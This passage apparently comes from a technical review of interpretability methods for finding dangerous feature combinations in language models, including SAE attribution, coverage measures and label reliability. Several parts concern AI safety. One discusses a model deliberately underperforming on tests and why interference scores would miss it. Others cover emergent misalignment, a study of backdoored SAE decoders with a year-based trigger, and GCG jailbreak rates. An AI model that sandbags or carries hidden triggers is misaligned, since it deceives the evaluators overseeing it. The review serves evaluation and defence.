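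Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real failures at the top of the list as the list gets longer. A random ranking's score would equal the model's failure rate. One model trained on 4 per cent of the commands failed on 29.7 per cent of the test. The interference ranking scored 0.459 for this model, compared with 0.297 for a random ranking. A larger model trained on 8 per cent failed on only 4.3 per cent of the test, and the interference ranking scored 0.146, compared with 0.043 for a random ranking. The interference ranking did better than a random one in all 11 reported settings, though sometimes by as little as 0.01.

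In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with success or failure than did two simpler predictors, how often the model had seen each concept and how often it had seen them together. Lu and colleagues also trained a set of models on identical data with different random starting points, and kept the 75 that still made enough mistakes. A model's own angles predicted its failures better than another model's did in about 55 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Most of what the score measures therefore seems to be common to models with the same training data. This means it reveals less about an individual model, but an evaluator might be able to reuse a ranking from one model on a similar one.

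#### The tests on language models

For larger models, Lu and colleagues used questions that join two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately, so a failure meant that it had not combined them. They also tested whether models could recall facts in languages other than English. They represented the fact with the model's activations on an English prompt, and the language with a set of perpendicular directions calculated from ordinary text in that language. Because these directions don't overlap with one another, the score depends only on how much they overlap with the fact.

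| Task | Model | Failure rate (random ranking) | Interference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-fact questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-fact questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Among the ten languages, the gain for Llama-3.2-3B was largest in Dutch and smallest in Korean. With two further models, the ranking beat the failure rate in 19 of 20 model-language pairs. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that, because its training included so much Chinese text, this model may recall facts directly in Chinese, which would leave it with nothing to combine.

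The angles help predict failures, but only weakly for any one question. For Llama's two-fact questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21. When the paper groups questions into bins and compares the averages, the correlation is above 0.85 in magnitude, but an evaluator has to choose individual combinations, so the averaging doesn't help.

The ranking also relies on a fragile correction for clusters in the activations. These clusters reflect broad properties, such as the type of question, which can obscure the differences between concepts. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the score for Llama's two-fact questions fell to 0.778, slightly worse than a random ranking, and the correlation changed sign. They found this model's clusters by looking at plots, and used automatic clustering for the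 other models. For features such as "being tested", nobody knows which clusters' averages to subtract.

Another problem is that, on OLMo and Qwen, accuracy on two-fact questions did not rise steadily over roughly the first tenth of the ranking, the part that matters most to someone with a small budget. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar concepts may sometimes reinforce each other instead of interfering.

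#### Errors of competence

All these failures are mistakes, but a concerning combination need not involve a mistake. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests has to reliably combine "being tested" with "withholding information". If the two directions are perpendicular, their interference score is zero and the pair goes to the bottom of the list, even though, according to Lu and colleagues, the model should combine concepts best when their directions are perpendicular. A low score is therefore not a reason to skip a pair when looking for deception or sandbagging.

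The method looks more promising for safety failures that do come from a lack of skill, which seems to be why the model gave a harmful answer to Weng and colleagues' Hindi prompt. An evaluator could rank harmful topics by their interference with each language and test the highest-scoring ones first. Lu and colleagues did not try this.

They also avoided SAEs, because SAEs require extra assumptions, and instead measured angles between activations from example texts. With SAE latents, a computer could calculate the cosines for all 1.5 million pairs on Weng and colleagues' list in about a second. But when an SAE splits one concept between two latents, their directions may be very similar, so pairs that represent a single concept could fill the top of the list. The score also compares directions at one layer, so there is no obvious way to use it to rank a pair with one feature from an early layer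 and one from a late layer.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If a model has already misbehaved, an evaluator can look for the features that contributed to the behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, sometimes makes this easier because the model behaved well before it and badly after it. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow fault, such as giving inaccurate health information, also makes it misbehave in unrelated ways.

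Researchers at OpenAI studied this in 2025 by comparing the two versions of a model. As Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, the comparison had two steps:

1. The researchers measured the latents of an SAE in both versions and shortlisted those whose activation had changed most.
2. They steered the model with each shortlisted latent, generated many answers, and had a language model grade them for misbehaviour.

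The second step provides causal evidence, but it takes too much computation to run on every latent, so the results depend on which latents are shortlisted. The latents that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning on health questions will presumably make latents for medicine more active, whether or not those latents do any harm. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the problem to get worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once. The comparison also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves, and an outside assessor may have access only to the final model.

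For combinations, an evaluator could count how often two latents activate together in each version. A pair that rarely activated together before fine-tuning but often does afterwards would be a natural candidate for a search, even if neither latent has become more active on its own. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the comparison only for single latents. An SAE trained on the earlier version may lack a latent for something the model learned later.

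### Attributing a bad answer to latents

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the shortlist with one made using only the misbehaving model. They took prompts that sometimes led to a bad reply and sometimes to a good one, and estimated how much each latent contributed to each reply.

Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average vector over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the reply, which falls as the reply becomes more probable, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. The attribution of latent $i$ at token $t$ is

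$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The first factor, with the minus sign, measures how fast the loss falls as the amount of the latent's direction increases. The second measures how much more of that direction is present than usual. Their product estimates how much resetting the direction to its average level would raise the loss. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each latent, and the SAEs that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use typically have 2 million latents. A single gradient calculation per reply gives estimates for all of them.

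They then subtract the attribution for the good reply from the attribution for the bad one. Both replies follow the same prompt, so the excess is the same for both and only the gradient differs. An invented case with three latents shows why each part of the calculation matters:

| Latent | Excess over average | Fall in loss per unit, bad reply | Attribution, bad reply | Attribution, good reply | Difference |
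|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 6.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

C is the most active latent, but it makes both replies more likely, as a latent for the prompt's topic might. B has the steepest gradient and would probably be good for steering, but it is barely active, so it cannot explain much of this reply. A is the best candidate, and if the estimate is right, resetting A would make the bad reply about 59 per cent less likely.

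The researchers averaged these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of replies. They used 35 pairs from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences and tested them by steering. They also tested the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. More latents in the first set changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

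The same latent ranked first in both cases. It also made a well-behaved model misbehave more than any other tested latent did, with reported increases of 53 per cent in misalignment and 40 per cent in undesirable validation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because emotional political arguments activated it most and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme replies. An evaluator who picked latents by topic, such as violence or deception, could easily have missed this one because it seems to represent a tone of voice.

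#### From latents back to inputs

An evaluator could follow Sharkey's suggestion of working back through the network by using the same formula with a late latent's activation as the target instead of the reply's probability. The latents with the highest attributions would then be the targets for the next step back. Dupre la Tour and Mossing stop at a middle layer and do not look for new inputs. For that last stage, the evaluator could use a token-replacement search such as EPO.

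Attribution could partly solve the problem that Graham and colleagues' backdoor experiment left open, because it requires examples of the bad behaviour and good replies to the same prompts, rather than examples of the trigger. This requirement is easier to meet, but a model with an undiscovered backdoor may never have shown the behaviour, in which case there are no examples to use.

The estimate can also fail because it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the latent returns to its average level. If the latent's effect has levelled off, so that small changes in the latent make no difference, the gradient is near zero and the latent appears irrelevant. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention more accurate variants for such cases but use the simple estimate.

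### From suspicious features to suspicious combinations

Attribution scores each latent separately, so it cannot directly show that two latents matter together. Suppose two latents have activations $a$ and $b$, which are normally 0 but both equal 1 on a certain prompt, and the model's tendency to misbehave depends on them in one of three ways.

| Tendency to misbehave | Attribution of each latent | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
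|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ (needs both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a + b$ (each adds its own share) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the smaller of 1 and $a + b$ (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the behaviour needs both latents, both get high scores and make the shortlist. But they get the same scores when each latent contributes separately, so an evaluator has to remove both at once to tell the two cases apart. When either latent is enough on its own, both score zero and the method misses the pair.

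A shortlist of 100 latents contains only 4,950 pairs. An ADAPT run takes 80 seconds, so one GPU could search for every pair in under five days. Attribution therefore makes the search manageable if the important latents are on the list.

Going further and combining the few latents with the highest scores can go wrong, as an example from software engineering shows. Programs often fail only when several settings interact, and engineers locate such faults by listing the combinations of settings that occur in failing tests and removing those that also occur in passing ones. In *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) used this method to explain why a program might classify a tortoise as a reptile. Using a database that described animals by 16 attributes, they looked for attributes of the tortoise that no non-reptile shared.

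No single attribute was enough to distinguish reptiles, since 79.2 per cent of the other animals also lacked feathers. No pair was enough either, but several triples were, including being toothless, four-legged and not aquatic. The three attributes that best distinguished reptiles individually were having four legs, having no teeth and being about the size of a cat, but some other animals shared all three. Kuhn and colleagues overstate this when they say there were many such animals, because by their own figures only 2.1 per cent of the animals were both toothless and four-legged. Still, the strongest individual attributes do not necessarily make the most distinctive combination, so it is better to count the combinations themselves.

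An evaluator could do the same with transcripts, looking for sets of latents that are active together in bad replies and never in good ones. With few transcripts, many sets can fit this pattern by chance. Suppose there are 35 bad replies and 35 good ones, and each of the 4,950 pairs is active in 1 reply in 10 for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. About 33 pairs would still appear in at least five bad replies and no good ones. The evaluator would therefore have to check any sets found this way on new transcripts before spending time on a search.

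### Neuron coverage

An evaluator who has no bad behaviour to start from can look for parts of the model that existing tests have not reached. Software engineers do the same for programs by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run. Lines that no test has run may contain undetected faults.

Neuron coverage applies the idea to neural networks. Pei and others introduced it in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool for testing networks with access to their internals. In its simplest form, it is

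$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

Later versions are stricter. One divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another, boundary coverage, counts how often the tests push neurons above or below that range. Most of this work concerned image networks, but in *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2.

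#### Whether coverage detects errors

The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They slightly changed the spelling or wording to make two more sets, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In one task, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" didn't change its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

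When Ren and colleagues added texts that caused errors, coverage usually rose. For one kind of alteration, boundary coverage of Llama 2 went from 0.450 to 0.675. But harmless alterations had almost the same effect, because unfamiliar text produces unfamiliar activations whether or not the model makes a mistake. In models with Llama's type of architecture, boundary coverage rose by an average of 0.216 with harmless alterations and 0.221 with those that caused errors. Across all measures and models, the extra coverage from errors was only 0.32 per cent, according to the abstract. (The results section also gives 0.28 per cent, and the table of changes averages about 0.23 percentage points.) Many of the differences were statistically significant but too small to be of much use.

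#### Whether coverage tracks variety

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. These sets were at least as large as the original but much more repetitive, so a good measure should rank them lower. The measures ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 configurations for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. The researchers also compared texts from one category with texts from two, and the measures ranked these as expected in 30 of 33 configurations.

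Some measures failed because the original texts already received the highest possible score. With a low threshold, those texts activated every neuron in BERT. An evaluator who used a low threshold for SAE latents could run into the same problem and conclude from a handful of texts that the tests had covered nearly everything.

#### Whether coverage helps to generate tests

In the last experiment, a program started from 1,000 texts and altered them at random, for example by replacing words with synonyms, until it had made 10,000 new ones. In the guided versions, it kept any text that increased coverage and altered it further. The number of new texts that made the model answer wrongly was as follows:

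| Guidance | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Simple neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neurons pushed above or below their training range | 1,815 |
| Neurons pushed above their training range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

With all three measures, the share rose from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. This agrees with the abstract, but the figure of 3.35 per cent in the introduction does not match the results. The program found 29 per cent more errors from the same number of texts. Simple neuron coverage added only 15 errors, which could easily be due to chance. The helpful measures reward activations outside the training range, so an evaluator might do better to look for unusually strong activations than for neurons that no test has activated.

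### Coverage of combinations

All the measures in that table treat neurons one at a time, but software engineers also measure how well tests cover combinations. In t-way testing, a set of tests must include every possible combination of values for any $t$ of the program's settings. For example, three on/off switches can be set in eight ways, but four tests are enough to cover every pair: all off, the first two on, the first and third on, and the last two on. For any two switches, these tests include off–off, off–on, on–off and on–on. Ten switches can be set in 1,024 ways, yet six tests can cover every pair.

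A measure called combinatorial testing coverage applies this to the neurons in one layer, treating each as on or off. Of the measures that Ren and colleagues review, it is one of the closest to what an evaluator of feature combinations needs. It also counts states in which one neuron is on and the other is off, so it could register a pattern like the one in the Hindi example. Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments because of the computation it requires, but this is a much smaller problem for pairs than for large groups. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, which a computer can track, but 11.4 billion triples.

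The efficiency of t-way testing doesn't carry over to neural networks. Six tests are enough to cover every pair of settings for ten switches because a software tester can set the switches in any combination. An evaluator can't use an input to set a model's features directly, so for each pair they have to find a text that activates both features. One text will also activate many other pairs, but the evaluator can't plan which ones.

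Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. This makes the measurements more stable, but high activation at one token in 100 barely changes the average. To measure whether tests have covered a combination of features at the same token, an evaluator would have to count activations token by token.

### Coverage of SAE latents

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so an uncovered neuron gives an evaluator little idea of what kind of test is missing. SAE latents have labels, which makes gaps in coverage easier to interpret. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of coverage over SAE latents, called feature activation coverage, to improve training data.

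They begin with a large collection of text relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic messages, and use a language model to pick out the latents that relate to the task. A latent counts as active in a text if its highest activation at any token passes a threshold. If $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of relevant latents that are active somewhere in the large collection, and $F_{\text{data}}$ the set that are active somewhere in the dataset under examination, then

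$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

If the large collection activates 200 relevant latents and the dataset activates 150 of those, coverage is 0.75 and 50 latents are missing.

Li and colleagues then generate texts for the missing latents. A language model writes a few candidates from a latent's label, and the SAE measures how strongly each one activates the latent. The researchers show the language model one candidate that activates the latent strongly and one that activates it weakly, ask for more, and keep those that pass the threshold. GPT-4o did not have this feedback in Graham and colleagues' experiment. Texts written with this feedback covered more latents than texts written from the label alone.

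In toxicity detection, a Llama model's score rose from 39.0 to 62.6 per cent after training on the new texts, compared with 49.6 per cent after training on the full human-labelled dataset. Across datasets, the correlation between coverage and this score was 0.95. When the researchers generated texts for 30, 60, 90 and then 100 per cent of the missing latents, performance improved at each step. Generating more texts for the same latents helped less.

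This is good evidence that a model can learn more from examples that fill gaps in its training data's latent coverage, but it doesn't show that testing the model on such examples would reveal dangerous behaviour. Coverage also depends on the large collection used to define which latents are relevant. A latent that never activates in that collection cannot count as missing, even if a rare trigger would activate it. Li and colleagues add that latents from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, which can depend on mechanisms spread over several layers.

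#### Extending the measure to pairs

Tests can cover every relevant latent individually and still miss combinations of them. For example, if 200 texts each activate only one of 200 relevant latents, and each activates a different one, they cover every latent but none of the 19,900 pairs.

Counting pairs instead would be simple. A program would record which relevant latents pass their thresholds together in each text of a test set, then list the pairs that never do. An evaluator could then use Li and colleagues' method to write texts for each missing pair, giving a language model the labels of both latents and scoring each text by the weaker of the two activations. None of these studies tried this.

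However, the list would be long and mostly useless. Many pairs are missing from the tests because their concepts are unrelated, and the count doesn't show which pairs would be dangerous. The other methods could help shorten the list. If 40 of the 200 latents also had high attributions for some known bad behaviour, they would form 780 pairs. An evaluator who spent 80 seconds on each pair could search for all those the tests had missed in at most about 17 hours.

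## Whether the features mean what their labels say

A search for pairs of features is useful only if the features mean what their labels say. A pair of labels is less reliable than either label alone. If each label is right for 80 per cent of the texts that activate its latent, and the errors are independent, both labels are right for only 64 per cent of the texts that activate both latents. Since 2025, researchers have measured several kinds of error in features, mostly for single SAE latents in small open models.

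### Latents that respond to particular words

Researchers often look for latents for a behaviour by comparing text that shows the behaviour with text that doesn't. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this method on reasoning. They collected 64-token passages of step-by-step reasoning and of ordinary text from the Pile, and recorded every latent's highest activation in each passage. For each latent, they measured the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and they kept the 100 latents with the largest gaps. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

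The word "wait" is common in written-out reasoning, so a latent that responds only to that word would also be on the list. To test for this, Ma and colleagues took the words that most activated each latent and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In each setting, between 45 and 90 per cent of the 100 latents became more active. This range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and counts only the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. At 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect, the share was between 23 and 66 per cent in the 14 main settings, with an average of 44 per cent.

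About a quarter of the latents in those settings did not respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 of these per setting. Gemini processed the passages that activated a latent most and suggested a pattern the latent might detect. It then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages to remove the pattern while keeping the argument. Text without reasoning was a counterexample if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning passages. A paraphrase was a counterexample if its activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Within the limit of ten rounds per latent, Gemini found counterexamples for all 248 latents tested, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

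The test is strict enough that a latent that tracks reasoning nine times out of ten could fail it, because a few counterexamples are enough. Gemini also made the final classification. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents and allow that a model may spread reasoning over many features. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any latent labelled by comparing two sets of text. A "being tested" latent found by comparing exam questions with ordinary chat may only be detecting the words "choose one of the following".

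Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour words. Suppose that the directions in the dictionary are perpendicular and $\lambda$ is 1. The standard loss is then lowest when each latent equals its true strength minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. Let the word "wait" have a strength of 3, and let the rest of the reasoning be spread over 100 latents at 0.3 each. The two parts contribute equally to the activation vector, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3^2} = 3$, but the SAE keeps the word at 2.5 and sets the other 100 latents to zero. A loss that counts active latents would also set them to zero, because activating one would reduce the reconstruction loss by only 0.09 and add 1 to the penalty. Real dictionaries are messier, and Ma and colleagues present the argument as a motivation for their experiments rather than an account of how SAEs train.

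Latents of this kind are a particular problem for a search because token-replacement search is best at inserting words, as the ContextBench stories showed. If each latent in a pair responds to a word, any text that contains both words is a hit. An evaluator could run both tests on every feature before the search, then paraphrase each hit and check that it is still a hit. The tests are fairly quick. Finding the candidates and inserting words took about an hour per setting on one GPU, and the counterexamples took about two hours more.

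### Labels that don't predict effects

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of its top-ranked latents and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent for the three latents. Accuracy on AIME fell for two of them and was unchanged for the third. In their abstract, they call the changes minimal, although one was a fall of 24 percentage points. A latent that does not represent reasoning can evidently disrupt it. But a strong enough push in almost any direction might do the same, so they should also have tested random directions for comparison.

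Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) point out in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually check a latent's label by steering with that latent at one strength. Their own tests used several strengths, several latents together, and random directions.

One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model explained that it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. If the label also described the latent's effect, adding more of it should have produced more disclaimers. Instead, at a strength of 500, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B at a moderate strength, the model replaced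 its disclaimers with a collective "we" and remained coherent.

It is unclear how common these switches are. A strength of 500 is about a third of the average length of Qwen's activation vectors on the prompts, so the steering was strong. The researchers screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked latents and found no other coherent switch, though they say steering strong enough to change the model's style had usually already degraded its text. The result still matters for a search, because methods such as EPO-Inpainting can activate latents far more strongly than ordinary text does. Activating a latent through text is different from steering, but either may push the latent outside the range its label describes.

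The researchers also tested a combination of three Qwen latents, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder". When they subtracted any one of them at a strength of 500, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three at that strength, it kept the sentence structure but replaced the content with placeholders.

Steering with three features at once changed the activations about 1.9 times as much as steering with one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the result with random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs after joint steering and in 6 of 2,400 after random steering. Subtracting the philosophy latent alone at a similar size had a different effect from either. Evaluators therefore can't assume that steering with each feature separately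 predicts what the combination does.

Their remedy is to steer at several strengths, with the features separately and together, and to include random directions of matched size. Someone also has to read the outputs, because the usual automatic checks, which look for loops and abnormal lengths, did not flag some outputs that had only a third of the normal variety of words.

### Cases that a latent misses

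A latent labeled "harmful requests" can activate only on harmful requests and still miss many of them. Reading the passages that activate it won't reveal the ones it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They took 15 passages that activated a latent and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini did not see the label, so a bad label could not lower the score.

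Researchers examined 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Most responded well to new passages that should have activated them, but some with clear meanings did not. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair, people compared them with the latent's original examples, without knowing which passages had activated the latent. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate it indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that had activated it.

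Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about a million. The researchers found the same trend in all seven types of SAE they tested. An evaluator might prefer a large dictionary because it is more likely to contain a latent for something as specific as "withholding information", but that latent may also miss more cases.

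These averages are probably too favourable for safety work. Tian and colleagues left out latents that appeared fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and latents that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. In the largest dictionaries, this removed 79 per cent of the latents, and a latent for deliberate underperformance might well be rare enough to be excluded. They also counted any activation above zero, whereas an evaluator would set a high threshold. The test compares a latent only with its own examples. If all the examples for "harmful requests" are about explosives, the latent could have perfect sensitivity and never activate on a request about poison.

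Combining latents makes the losses worse. Suppose two latents each catch 70 per cent of the cases where their own concept is present. If their errors are independent, both are active in only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49$ per cent of the cases where both concepts are present. If the errors are not independent, the figure could be as low as 40 per cent, when the latents never miss the same case, or as high as 70 per cent, when they miss exactly the same cases. The table gives the same calculation for other values. The top two rows use averages like those of Tian and colleagues, and the bottom row uses the minimum recall for Weng and colleagues' list of safety latents.

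| Each latent catches | Both, if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 86% | 86% | 93% |
| 86% | 74% | 72% | 86% |
| 70% | 49% | 40% | 70% |
| 20% | 4% | 0% | 20% |

Some misses have a known cause, called feature absorption. If a dictionary has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity loss is lower when the SAE activates only the algebra latent on an algebra problem. The mathematics latent then fails to activate on inputs that the more specific latent covers. Similarly, a "deception" latent might fail to activate on invoice fraud because the dictionary has a separate latent for it.

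An evaluator can miss fewer cases by using a group of latents for each concept and counting the concept as present if any of them is active. If three latents each independently catch 70 per cent of cases, the group would catch 97 per cent, and a pair of groups would catch about 95 per cent of cases where both concepts are present. Groups also produce more false alarms. If each latent is wrongly active on 1 per cent of other texts, a group is wrongly active on about 3 per cent, and the rate at which both concepts are wrongly detected in the same text rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000.

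### Unstable dictionaries and latents

An SAE's latents also depend on its training settings. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Leask and colleagues showing that no set of basic features stays the same across dictionaries of different sizes. Weng and colleagues' counts of safety latents varied with other settings too. A hit may therefore reflect one dictionary rather than the model. An evaluator could check this by training a second SAE with different settings, finding its nearest latents for the same concepts, and measuring whether the hit activates those too.

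Latents can also react to trivial changes in the text. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Li and others (a different group from the one that measured feature activation coverage) manipulated latents by making small changes to the input. According to another summary of this research, such changes can alter the latents without altering the model's own activations very much. This is a serious problem for an input search, which makes many small changes, each chosen because it raises a latent. The search could end with a text that exploits a quirk of the encoder but leaves the model's internal state mostly unchanged.

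Saiyed and colleagues studied a different kind of robustness, resistance to jailbreaks. They inserted an SAE into the model, so that later layers received the reconstruction instead of the original activations. Across six models, the GCG attack had a median success rate of 55.0 per cent without the SAE and 19.05 per cent with it, even though the attackers could optimise their text against the model with the SAE. Attacks designed for the ordinary model also worked less well when the SAE had fewer active latents. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, they succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time with about 11 active latents and 21.2 per cent with about 310.

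One possible explanation is that the SAE discards some of the information that makes the jailbreak work, in which case an evaluator who looks only at latents would miss it too. But inserting an SAE can also make a model worse in general. In separate tests on Llama 3.1 8B, inserting an unaltered SAE reduced the median share of programming tasks solved from 67.6 to 20.1 per cent, and a damaged model may also be bad at following harmful instructions. These results measure the model's output, so they don't establish how stable any one latent is.

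The practical safeguard is to test variants of each hit. The evaluator could make 100 copies with small changes in spelling or wording that preserve the meaning, and report how many are still hits. If a hit requires two latents to be above their thresholds, and each independently stays above its threshold on 90 copies, about 81 copies remain hits. Checking each hit with a probe that reads the activations directly would also help. If the latent rises sharply but the probe's output doesn't, the search may have exploited an error in the encoder.

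### Tampered autoencoders

Few assessors can afford to train SAEs for every layer of a large model, so many download them. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious supplier could hide a behaviour in the SAE. They altered only the decoder, which turns latents back into activations, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. With the altered SAE inserted, the model usually added an unrequested line to programs it was asked to write. The line was a harmless marker.

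This worked at every layer tested in three small models, with success rates from 50.4 to 98.6 per cent. Another version was meant to add the line only if the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the altered SAE added the line in 98.6 per cent of the 2024 prompts and none of the 2023 ones. Four layers later, it behaved correctly for both years on only 7.9 per cent of tasks.

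Standard checks would often have missed the change. One common check measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Ahlers and colleagues assessed nine altered SAEs this way, and eight lost less than 4 percentage points or improved slightly. The ninth fell from 76.8 to 60.5 per cent, which a careful user might notice.

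This attack does not affect an evaluator who only reads latents, because the untouched encoder gives the same readings for the same activations. It can, however, distort follow-up experiments. Suppose the evaluator deletes the "withholding information" latent by passing the remaining latents through the decoder, and the model's answer changes. The tampering, rather than the deletion, might have caused the change. The evaluator can check for this by running the model with the SAE inserted but nothing deleted. Subtracting only the deleted latent's contribution from the original activations is safer still, because it does not use the rest of the decoder.

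An attacker who altered an SAE's encoder could presumably hide a latent's activity from the evaluator, though Ahlers and colleagues did not try this. An evaluator who gets both the model and its SAEs from the developer being evaluated should therefore train at least one SAE independently and compare its readings with those from the developer's SAEs.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a useful task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes and SAE-based classifiers on harmful requests, some of them wrapped in jailbreaks, and on harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests paired alarming text with an innocuous instruction, such as counting its words. They then tested both kinds of classifier on other datasets with new jailbreaks and new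 innocuous instructions.

On unfamiliar prompts, a probe that could use every number in the activation vector did better than classifiers built on SAE latents. It scored about 0.999, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. The researchers had expected the SAEs to do better, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. No single latent could separate even the training examples properly. Classifiers that used several latents did very well on familiar prompts but less well on new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

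Part of the reason is that the SAEs lose information. When the team trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes' score fell by 0.048 on new prompts but hardly changed on familiar ones. The team also considered that harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could not capture it in a few latents. They guessed that both explanations were partly right. The second is the bigger problem for Sharkey's idea, because searching for two or three features works only if a few features are enough to identify the concerning state.

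Other groups had similar results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that SAEs seemed promising for several uses, such as detecting accidental patterns in data, but that simple methods without SAEs did about as well. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also mention work at Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour. This task is closer to an evaluator's purpose than detecting harmful prompts.

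After these results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. Later that year, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains, it gave up the broader goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now judges its methods on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few latents, and it concluded that tests on practical tasks would have taught it more. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) points to work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, where a simple method worked better than complex ones.

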